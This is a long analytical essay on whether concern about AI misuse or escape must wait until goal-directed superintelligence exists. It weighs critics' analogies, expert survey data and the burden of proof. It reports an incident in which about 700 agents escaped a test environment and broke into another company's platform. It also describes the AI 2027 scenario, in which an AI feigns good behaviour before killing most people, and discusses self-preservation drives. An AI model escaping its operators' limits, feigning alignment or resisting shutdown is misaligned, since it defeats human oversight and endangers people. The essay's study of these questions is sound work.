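# Whether AI must exist and have goals before its misuse or escape is worth worrying about

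## The objection that hostile AI is as unreal as a mythical creature

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that would otherwise take human thought. Some people who study it warn that its products could do great harm if someone uses them as weapons or if they escape their makers' control. Others reply that the warnings concern a machine nobody has built, and they usually compare the danger to a monster, a fairy tale, a cloned dinosaur or overcrowding on Mars. These comparisons express the same objection, that the misuse or escape of AI is not a meaningful concern until AI systems with goals exist. Whether the objection holds matters in practice because governments and companies have to decide how much to spend on protection and when to start.

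The objection took its current form in September 2026, when the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He argued that nobody knows how to create superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks, or even whether it can be created. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast quantities of text to predict what comes next. Newport thinks that making them larger will not be nearly enough and that many key innovations are still missing. AI companies answer that their models will find the missing pieces by programming better versions of themselves, which Newport dismisses as a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. He does expect the pursuit of superintelligence to cause damage, but on a smaller scale, with "more cyber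 mayhem than catastrophic risk".

A blunter version of the objection followed three weeks later. On the website Hot Air, Welborn (2026), in *Super Intelligence Doomers Want to Control a Monster That Doesn’t Exist*, quoted the opening of an article that Jordan Schachtel had published at American Greatness on 2 October. The site Dossier reprinted the full article under the same title. "Super Intelligence" in the title means AI. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump had just ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Schachtel adopted the new terms throughout his article, which once refers to the company OpenAI as "OpenSI".

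The monster Schachtel dismisses is a sentient AI with a will of its own. In the summer of 2026, the press reported that AI models had broken out of test environments. Schachtel traces every publicly examined case to engineers who failed to secure the environment. "Software does not have an independent desire for freedom," he writes. But he accepts that powerful models need testing, monitoring and sometimes restriction.

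### The warning of September 2026

Newport was reacting to a resignation two days earlier. On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and explained why in a series of posts on X. He wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Coxon had spent about three years in research at the two companies, but only about four months of that at Anthropic.

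Researchers had left both companies over safety before, but this time current employees agreed in public. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

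TheWrap (2026) printed a further remark by Hubinger that Newport did not quote: "I think the risk from present models is low." Hubinger worries instead about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors. He and Newport are closer in their views of present AI than the headlines suggest, since neither thinks that a machine able to exterminate humanity exists. They disagree about whether today's models could lead to such a machine, and how long that would take. Comparing the machine to a mythical creature because it does not exist therefore does not refute Hubinger, who already agrees that it doesn't.

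The 10% figure should be treated with similar care, because Hubinger offered it as a personal estimate and his posts contained no calculation that others could check. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his part in developing modern AI, called it "not unreasonable" on British television, while a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a doom loop. Philip Ball complained in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that journalists had hardly asked where such claims come from and had assumed that the people who make the technology must know best.

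Some sceptics suspect that the warnings are a sales tactic, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. That motive doesn't fit Coxon well, since he left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. It is harder to rule out for Anthropic itself, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic also listed existential risk to humanity among the risk factors in its prospectus, but companies list many remote risks there for legal protection. Newport thinks the employees are sincere and in the grip of an ideology. Even if they are sincere, they could be wrong about what AI will do.

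### Earlier comparisons

"Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, told a conference in San Francisco on 9 March 2016. He had made the same comparison the year before. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that Ng also said robots might some day be intelligent enough for people to worry about, and that he did not mind if others formed committees to study the matter, as long as he did not have to sit on one. He thought job losses were a much nearer problem. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later replied that a better comparison is a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. In September 2026, a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint repeated Ng's line against Coxon and Hubinger and urged readers to worry about cybersecurity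 and privacy first.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, made a more technical version of this objection in May 2024, while at Meta. A researcher leaving OpenAI had written of the urgent need to learn how to control AI systems much smarter than people. LeCun answered that the field should first have some idea of how to design a system "smarter than a house cat". Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that he credits cats with a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some reasoning and a capacity for planning, and that he found none of these in the AI of the day. In the same exchange he compared the demand for control to calling for safe long-haul jet travel in 1925, before anyone had invented the turbojet. Engineers made jets safe by building and refining them over decades,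 and he expected AI to become safe the same way.

LeCun's view has changed little since. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he says that current systems do not come close to animals in understanding the physical world or in planning. He says they lack a world model, which would take the present state of the world and an imagined action and predict the state that would follow. A system with such a model could search for a sequence of actions that leads to a chosen result. LeCun argues that a pure LLM does no such search, although he grants that some newer systems, which he no longer counts as pure LLMs, generate many candidate answers and select among them. In the same conversation he says he is certain that machines will one day match human intelligence in every domain. He therefore agrees with the people he criticises that such machines will come,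 but he is sceptical that the current approach will produce them and that the matter is urgent.

Newport again offers the comparison closest to a mythical creature. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, from early November 2025, he imagined a speaker at a bioethics conference lecturing for an hour on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would interrupt to ask why anybody expects cloned dinosaurs. Newport wrote that he would turn to the fences "once you convince me we're actually close to cloning dinosaurs". The demand is fair, and he was right that people who warn of superintelligence often skip the question of how anyone would build it. But one of his supporting facts is now outdated. He wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond simple demonstration programs, so AI building better AI was out of the question. Ten months later, Coxon said in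 an interview that he had done little programming himself while building frontier models, because other AI systems now did much of it.

Sceptics made two further arguments in 2026. The first is that the fear comes from fiction. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* calls runaway AI a persistent trope of science fiction, and Ball traces it from *Frankenstein* to Karel Čapek's 1920 play, in which factory-made robots wipe out humanity. But the age of a story has little bearing on whether its subject could exist, since submarines appeared in novels too. The second argument is that the fear misdirects attention. Ball quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, as warning that governments lose sight of who holds power now when they build regulation "around a future fantasy". This complaint could be sound even if superintelligence were ten years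 off, because it is about how to divide limited political effort.

The latest long contribution is *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which the psychologist Steven Pinker published on 23 November 2026. He starts from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which a superintelligent AI appears to behave well for a time, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. One of its co-authors, the blogger Scott Alexander, has put the probability that AI will extinguish humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker distinguishes this sort of "AI doom" from "AI safety", a distinction most of the critics above would recognise.

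### What the words mean

Much of the disagreement comes from terms that people use for anything from a chatbot to a god. The most concrete of these is *AI agent*, which means an AI model set up to carry out a task over many steps, using tools, with little human direction. Newport (2026) explains the mechanism in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. An ordinary computer program sends the language model a description of a goal and the current situation, and prompts it for the next step. The program carries out the suggestion, updates its description of the situation, and prompts the model again. A "goal" here is just an outcome that the system's behaviour reliably steers towards, whether or not the system wants anything.

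Newport points out that millions of software developers use such agents every day without alarm. He worries only about agents whose operators supply hacking tools, remove the model's refusals, put few checks on what the program will execute, and leave it running unsupervised for days.

*Misuse* is harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an AI system, such as by having an agent break into a bank or using a model to help design a virus. *Escape* means that an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set, without their permission. Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) recounts the best-known example, from July 2026, in which some 700 autonomous agents that OpenAI had built got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a French AI platform. Newport calls OpenAI's conduct negligent and Schachtel blames bad configuration for incidents of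 this type, but an incident still counts as an escape when the operators are at fault.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is an AI about as capable as humans across most cognitive work. Definitions vary, which affects any forecast. Ball cites the usual one, the ability to do any cognitive task at least as well as an average person, and objects that AI companies quietly drop empathy and anything else they cannot measure. LeCun rejects the term because human intelligence is itself specialised. If it were general, he argues, a cheap gadget could not beat a person at chess.

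Superintelligence is a step beyond AGI. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The Greek news site Reporter.gr recalled his definition in *Ο Τραμπ αλλάζει όνομα και στην τεχνολογία* when the White House adopted the term. Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* warns of the resulting confusion. A government report on the risks of "super intelligence" could now be about chatbots people already use or a machine that nobody has built.

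### Three premises and three readings

Written out as an argument, the objection looks like this:

1. No capable AI with goals of its own exists or is in sight.
2. Only such a system could cause the harm that people fear.
3. A danger deserves no concern until its source exists.

Therefore the misuse or escape of AI deserves no concern now.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but is unsupported if any of them is false. None of the critics quoted so far asserts all three. Newport rejects the claim that only a machine with its own goals could do the damage: "you don't need superintelligence to create a super amount of harm". Ball lists disinformation, attacks on essential internet services and help with bioweapons among the risks of malicious people using AI, and Persuasion's essay accepts that someone could use AI to design deadly viruses. Writers mostly rely on this premise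 without stating it, by showing that software has no desires and then writing as though that ruled out the danger.

The premises about existence and timing also depend on each other. Few people would say that we should wait until a bridge or a reactor is built before thinking about how it could fail. A more defensible rule, and the one Newport applies to his dinosaurs, is that concern should begin when the source of danger is close. Everyone grants that superintelligence does not exist today, but a critic who adopts this rule must also show that it is not close.

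Someone who says "No such machine exists" may hold any of three positions. A safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about LLMs asked him which he held in a reply beneath the dinosaur essay: that superintelligence is impossible, like time travel; that it is possible but more than twenty years away; or that it might well arrive within twenty years, but it is still odd to discuss it. A stronger version of the third position than the researcher's is that nothing useful can be done yet.

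If superintelligence is impossible, nobody needs to worry about a superintelligent machine, but hardly anyone prominent claims that it is. Ng and LeCun both deny that it is impossible, and Newport says only that nobody knows. One reader of Newport's fairy-tale essay tried to prove it, arguing that a superintelligent machine would make no mistakes and never need human help, but that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any fixed set of axioms leaves some statements undecided, and that people can sometimes settle these by judgement. However, Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require infallibility, and the same reader accepts that a fallible machine might outperform people at most economically valuable work, which would be enough to worry Hubinger.

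If superintelligence is merely far off, the objection shows only that concern can wait, and how long depends on how far off superintelligence is and how long protection takes to build. The comparisons to Mars and the dinosaurs are most naturally read this way. This version of the objection rests on a confident forecast. But if "we have no idea how to create such machines," we also don't know whether they will arrive sooner or later than forecast.

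LeCun's turbojet analogy is an example of the third thought, that nothing useful can be done yet. On this view, safety engineers need a design to work on, so any work done before one exists is wasted. A critic can believe this and still expect superintelligence soon. The view would be wrong if some protection proved useful against many designs, or took longer to put in place than the machine took to build.

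### How widely experts share these beliefs

There is little evidence on how many specialists accept each part of the objection. The most direct comes from a survey in Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field had drawn the statements from 42 earlier interviews in which AI researchers reacted to arguments about existential risk. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, a stricter definition than most.

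Three of the statements correspond closely to the dispute. Of the respondents, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The table gives these results and three related ones, with average ratings in the last three columns.

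| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
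| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The figures of 42% and 77% add up to 119%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 19% of them considered AGI too distant to worry about but still wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophe. These respondents evidently do not believe that AGI must exist before there is danger.

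Field found that the answers fall into two clusters. People who regard AI as a controllable tool tend to agree that future systems will lack goals, that operators can switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who see it as a potentially uncontrollable agent expect drives such as self-preservation to emerge and want researchers to take catastrophic risk seriously. The tool cluster was also less familiar with the safety literature. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Among respondents who knew the concept, 29% thought future AIs would be mere tools, compared with 41% of the rest.

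Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. That is possible, but the correlations are weak, and worrying about AI could instead lead people to read about it. Field gave participants a short reading on AI risk midway through the survey, and it barely changed their answers.

The sample supports only tentative conclusions. Only 87 of the 111 respondents reached the final third of the questionnaire, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme, in which Field did the study. There seem to have been only seven of them, since every average in their column is a multiple of one seventh. The small difference between academics and people in industry is more reliable than any result involving the safety researchers.

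The survey also predates the systems of 2026. The machine-learning specialists who responded were divided on whether AI would remain a tool, but they answered before that summer, when a swarm of agents broke out of a test environment into another company's computers. Nobody has published a repeat survey that would show whether the breakout changed their minds.

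## How a mythical creature differs from a machine not yet built

The comparison of hostile AI to a mythical creature depends on the fact that neither superintelligence nor dragons exist. But whether we should expect something to exist in the future depends on why it doesn't exist now, and those reasons differ.

### Four kinds of thing that do not exist

Some things, such as a round square, cannot exist because their description contradicts itself. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is also a contradiction in the idea of a program that can tell, for every possible program, whether it eventually stops running. Other things cannot exist because they would break the laws of physics. Inventors have drawn plausible-looking perpetual motion machines for centuries, but no machine can do work forever without a supply of energy.

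Other things could exist, but nobody is making them. A dragon without magic is one example. Flying reptiles with ten-metre wingspans once lived in what is now Texas, and bombardier beetles spray near-boiling liquid at attackers, so no law of nature obviously forbids an animal that combines the two. A commercial fusion power plant, which would make electricity by fusing light atoms, doesn't exist either, but thousands of engineers are working on it.

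A critic who dismisses superintelligence because it does not exist still has to explain which kind of nonexistent thing it resembles. Round squares and perpetual motion machines will never exist, and dragons will not exist at least until someone tries to make one. Fusion power plants do not exist today, but that could change.

Whether superintelligence is like a mythical creature depends on how the critic defines it. Turing's proof rules out a machine that solves every problem, but a machine could meet Bostrom's definition without doing that. Nobody has found a contradiction in his definition or a law of physics that such a machine would break, and several companies are openly trying to build one.

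### Five tests

The table below applies five tests to a dragon, a perpetual motion machine, a commercial fusion plant and a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

| Test | Dragon | Perpetual motion machine | Commercial fusion plant | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature contains an example of the key property | In pieces, in different animals | No | Yes, the Sun | Partly: the brain thinks, but only at human level |
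| A causal path leads there from the present | Nobody has described one | No, physics blocks it | Yes, and engineers can measure the distance left | Disputed, and nobody can measure the distance |
| Partial versions already work | No | No | Yes, in experiments | Yes, but unevenly |
| People are building it | No | Yes, for centuries | Yes | Yes |
| The belief rests on more than stories | No | Yes, but on mistaken designs | Yes, on physics and measurement | Yes for rising ability, less so for extinction |

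A fusion power plant is an example of a machine not yet built. In the 1950s the engineer John Lawson worked out the combination of temperature, density and confinement time a reactor needs to produce more energy than it takes in. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel pellet and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy out, although the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. Researchers are still a long way from a working power station, but they know roughly how large the remaining gap is.

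Superintelligence has a weaker natural example than fusion. The Sun shows that fusion can release energy on a huge scale, while the human brain shows only that matter can think as well as a human does. Even so, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, a sharp critic of AI fears, accepts the brain as a proof of concept. In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), he grants that the brain is ordinary matter and that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. He says that someone who met a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought nothing could go faster, but people went on to build motorcycles. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, objects that nobody knows whether computation can reproduce human intelligence. That objection matters less if a superintelligence only has to produce better work than people do, because it could do so without thinking as they do.

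Superintelligence scores worst on the causal path. It has no equivalent of Lawson's formula, so nobody can calculate how much computing power or data would yield a machine that outdoes people at nearly everything, or show that any amount would. Grba complains that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes how such a machine might take over the world but not how it would arise. This is a little unfair, because Bostrom spends a chapter on possible routes, but the chapter doesn't provide a design. Newport's complaint about missing innovations is much the same.

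AI has nevertheless advanced a long way without a theory of intelligence, as the writer Robert Wright points out in *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, a conversation with Yascha Mounk. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, expected to describe the features of human thought precisely and then build them into machines. Training large networks on data worked instead, and it produced capable systems that nobody fully understands. Without a theory of intelligence, nobody can say with confidence where the progress will stop.

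The evidence from late 2026 that partial versions of such a machine exist is strong. In October, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, and its models had spent an average of three hours of computing on each question, the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #189*. A month later, Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been unsolved since 1859. Philip Ball argues in Prospect that the real successes of AI come from models that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. His claim no longer holds, because Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers email. But AI's abilities remain uneven. In *AI #196*, which also reported the Riemann proof, Zvi called AI systems remarkably bad at writing.

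Efforts to build superintelligence are weaker evidence that it can be built than they seem. Meta has a division named Superintelligence Labs, whose head, Alexandr Wang, has warned against a "handover" of society to AI. The Random Archivist mocks this combination in *Man Building Superintelligence Warns Humanity About Superintelligence*. But even a well-funded effort shows only that somebody wants a thing and thinks it feasible, and inventors also worked hard on perpetual motion, which is impossible. The work on superintelligence does separate it from the dragon and from Newport's cloned dinosaur, because a possible thing is much more likely to appear when people are working on it.

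The belief in superintelligence rests partly on measurement and partly on storytelling. Test scores and new proofs are the grounds for thinking that AI systems will become more capable. The step from greater capability to human extinction relies much more on argument and on scenarios such as *AI 2027*. When it was published, Pinker notes, *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the single most likely year, though its authors' median estimates were somewhat later. Writing out a scenario in detail can expose hidden assumptions, but it doesn't make the scenario more probable, because each added step could turn out to be wrong.

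Something can also fail these tests and later turn out to be possible. Cegłowski compares the modern understanding of the mind to alchemy in the seventeenth century. Alchemists who wanted to turn base metals into gold could point to no example in nature, no path and no partial success, and their belief came largely from old books. Yet physicists have since made gold from other metals, by a method no alchemist could have imagined. A poor score therefore means there is little reason yet to expect a thing, not that it can never exist.

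### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Pinker's more basic objection is that the idea of superintelligence is confused. If so, superintelligence is as impossible as a round square, and no amount of progress could lead to it. In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged him on X to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that debates reward point-scoring, and repeated that most doom scenarios are preposterous, starting with the AI that is told to make paperclips and consumes human bodies as raw material. His first argument, which Alexander quotes in a reply, is that these scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power that can be extrapolated from animals to dull humans, to clever humans and on to an all-knowing machine. Pinker thinks instead that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others,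 and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Pinker had worked this out more fully in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published on Aaronson's blog as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). He defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball tactic that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and a tactic that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers will build better and better gadgets, none of them intelligent in general. He accepts that scores on different IQ tests correlate, which psychologists summarise in a number called *g*, but he compares *g* to horsepower, a meaningful measurement that doesn't explain how a car moves.

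Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence and offered an example instead. He imagined a computer that simulated Albert Einstein's brain and ran it a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. He then imagined adding sped-up versions of other great scientists and writers, with thousands of copies of each. Aaronson argued that almost anyone would call the result superintelligent, so whether people can build a superintelligence is an engineering question. He added that the engineering might take millennia, and that all the progress so far might have brought people no closer.

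Pinker replied that Einstein's brilliance did not extend to many other fields, and cited his call for a world government. He also argued that extra speed is of little use in science. The number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster barely helps, and faster thinking does not speed up experiments. In the comments, Aaronson replied that the simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's gift for guessing where to look, and the speed would add to it. That seems right, but Pinker's point about experiments still limits how fast even a brilliant machine could advance medicine or particle physics. The limit applies much less to mathematics and software, which need no laboratory and are the fields in which AI advanced fastest in 2026.

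Alexander puts less weight on thought experiments. He writes that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and his argument depends only on later models continuing the trend until they pass humans. In 2022, critics pointed out that GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two trophies on a table. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 solved the trophy problem easily, and a later internal OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pinker had also said in 2022 that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs. People now routinely use its successors for both.

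Alexander also argues that treating intelligence as roughly one thing works better than Pinker allows. Researchers have found a common factor like *g* in rats and primates. AI models that translate well also tend to write better sonnets and forecast politics more accurately, often without special training in either. He cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. This is good evidence against the prediction that AI would develop as a set of unrelated gadgets. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the correlation could break down in more capable models.

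In 2017 Garfinkel and colleagues published a parody that pretended to prove no machine could ever be larger than a human, because size is not a single quantity: a snake is long but not tall, and a bubble has a large surface but almost no substance. Yet a cruise ship is bigger than a person by any measure. The parody works because one thing can exceed another even when no single scale covers both. Suppose that a machine scores at least as well as the best human on every task, and better on most. It is then ahead no matter how much weight anyone gives each task, and nobody has to decide what intelligence really is. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only this kind of superiority, and only in practically every field. Superintelligence would therefore be a coherent idea even if Pinker is entirely right that intelligence is a bundle of separate mechanisms.

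The objection is stronger against certain forecasts. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* criticizes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for writing that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for ranking GPT-2 as a preschooler and GPT-4 as a clever high-school student. Extending a straight line through such points to predict when superintelligence will arrive assumes that equal steps on the scale stand for equal amounts of intelligence, and nobody has shown that they do.

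Alexander expects the improvement to level off at some point, so "extrapolated without limit" doesn't describe his position. He says only that nobody has a good reason to place that point just below human ability. His argument makes it hard to be confident that AI will stall soon, but it can't establish how far AI will go, because nobody has a good reason to place that point far above human ability either.

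Pinker has changed his position somewhat. According to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, he acknowledged in his September letter that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not foreseen how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously, and wants independent oversight and legal liability to deal with them. So even if he is right about superintelligence, he is not arguing that misuse and escape can wait.

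### Religion and expertise

Cegłowski's talk makes a second kind of criticism, separate from his technical objections. He asks his audience to imagine that people in robes come to the door and prove with a flawless argument that a UFO will arrive in two years. Someone who judged only the steps of the argument would accept it, but a sensible person would also notice the robes, the remote compound and the habit of speaking in unison, conclude that the visitors belong to a cult, and close the door. He sees the same signs in the fear of superintelligence, which he calls a religion for atheists. Its believers, he says, expect an all-powerful being who will save or destroy them, feel that time is short, and need money.

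Two years earlier, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had made a related charge in *The Myth Of AI* (2014), arguing that talk of AI adds "a layer of religious thinking" to a technical field. He says that in the history of religion, people have often given up power to serve a god when they were really serving the god's priests. Translation software works because millions of human translators supply examples of their work, usually unpaid. Lanier argues that the myth of an independent artificial mind hides their contribution and enriches whoever owns the computers.

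Neither comparison shows that a superintelligence is impossible or harmless. People may hold a true belief for religious reasons, and doubters can have psychological motives too, such as finding the idea of a superior machine humiliating. The comparison does reduce how much weight an outsider should give the believers' conviction. If they would have been just as certain had the danger been imaginary, their certainty is no evidence that it is real. The arguments and measurements still have to be judged on their merits, as Cegłowski does for the first half of his talk. In 2016 he could fairly complain that AI risk was beyond the reach of experiment, but researchers now test working systems for dangerous behaviour.

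Lanier also observes that AI researchers have repeatedly promised too much, and that each disappointment brought on an "AI winter" in which funding dried up. This observation does bear on the truth, at least about timing. Prospect gives an early example. Some of the field's founders expected machines with human-like powers of thought within a couple of decades of 1956, but even at chess, no computer beat the world champion until 1997. When a field has often announced its goal too early, its next announcement deserves somewhat less trust, but trust should recover when forecasts start to come true early, as Alexander's did.

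Whether the public should trust AI developers is a separate dispute. To support his complaint that journalists are credulous, Ball cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle" and wants many kinds of expertise in the discussion. She has a good case, because a forecast of human extinction depends on knowledge of epidemics, military command and how governments respond in a crisis, and training a language model teaches a person little about these subjects.

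But it would be odd to discount insiders on what their systems can do, the subject they know best. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, disputes the suspicion that such warnings are advertising. Companies discourage current staff from speaking about extinction, Zvi replies, which they would be unlikely to do if such talk helped sales, though executives speak about the danger whenever they like. In any case, Bender's criticism concerns how much weight to give testimony. A reader with no other evidence should take that criticism seriously, but it can't settle whether the testimony is true.

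### Predicted apocalypses that never came

Another reason for doubt is that people have predicted the end of the world many times. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* traces the modern, technological version of this fear to the years after the First World War, when writers across the West became convinced that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. Later generations expected the end to come from nuclear war, pollution, resource depletion, overpopulation and global warming. Some forecasters gave dates. The writer Andrew Doyle recalls that Guy McPherson, an ecology professor, predicted there would be no humans on Earth by 2026. Doyle notes that people who have heard many such claims will instinctively dismiss the warnings about AI.

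Unlike the comparison with religion, a record of false alarms is evidence that the next alarm will be false. When nothing but the record is known, a rule proposed by Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* trials without a success. The five fears listed above give a chance of one in seven, or about 14%, that the next one will come true. Twenty failed predictions would give one in 22, or about 4.5%. The rule is crude, because it treats the cases as alike and the earlier dangers as over, but it shows that a short run of failures can't on its own push the estimate far below the 10% that Hubinger gave.

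The record is also less informative than it looks, because nobody would survive to record that a prediction of human extinction had come true. Anyone who checks will find that all such predictions have failed so far, whether the risks were large or small. Mass starvation or the collapse of society would have left witnesses, so failed predictions of those do count against the people and methods that produced them.

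Some of the earlier fears were also partly right. The *Palladium* essay credits writers of the 1920s and 1930s with foreseeing that air forces would bomb cities indiscriminately, though they overrated what the bombing would achieve. Aaronson draws a similar lesson from Covid-19. In February 2020, a serious person's natural response was to explain why the frightening extrapolation must be wrong, but by March it had proved right. He grants that such skepticism is often the better attitude, as it was with the Y2K bug and with many outbreaks that died out.

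A record of failure can sometimes justify refusing to examine the next case. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion, some seventy years before physicists formulated the conservation of energy. The academicians were right, because every design made the same claim and failed for the same underlying reason. Predictions of the apocalypse do not share a single flaw. Overpopulation did not cause global famine, largely because farmers learned to grow more food, but that has no bearing on whether a machine might outwit its operators. *Palladium* concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should evaluate separately from the general trend.

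### The burden of proof

Nobody can prove that superintelligence won't happen, and people who warn about it sometimes fall back on this point. It is a weak argument, because nobody can prove that hostile aliens won't arrive either. If the lack of a disproof were enough, every imaginable danger would have an equal claim on public money, and some of those claims would conflict. One person could demand a halt to AI because it might kill everyone, while another could demand more of it because only AI might stop the aliens.

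Anyone who gives the warning should therefore describe the machine, explain how it could come about and give a reason to expect harm from it. Pinker thinks the usual case fails to do this. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his objection that the case is a long chain of abstract reasoning with one dubious assumption after another. Probability supports him up to a point. If a conclusion needs five steps, and each has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, the conclusion has about a 33% chance of being right. At 50% a step, the chance falls to about 3%. But this holds only if the harm can come about in just one way. If several routes lead to the same harm, each adds to the total probability, and a critic has to find fault with all of them.

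An argument that keeps changing is also hard to check. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument and no single text that a critic could answer. They founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have an interest in the outcome, but their complaint is reasonable. One reader objected that it is a mistake to accept only empirical evidence, which is also reasonable because nobody can observe human extinction and then draw conclusions from it. But the steps leading up to extinction would be observable, and anyone who issues the warning can predict them. Alexander made a prediction of this kind when he said that larger models would stop making GPT-3's mistakes. He was right, which supports his view of how AI improves but doesn't show whether a very capable system would turn on people.

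Critics who predict that superintelligence is not coming should be able to give reasons too, though those who are only unconvinced that it is coming don't need to prove anything. Cegłowski opens his talk with physicists who wondered in 1945 whether an atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. They settled the question by calculation because they understood the nuclear reactions involved. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for superintelligence, so neither the people who fear it nor those who dismiss it can claim that sort of confidence.

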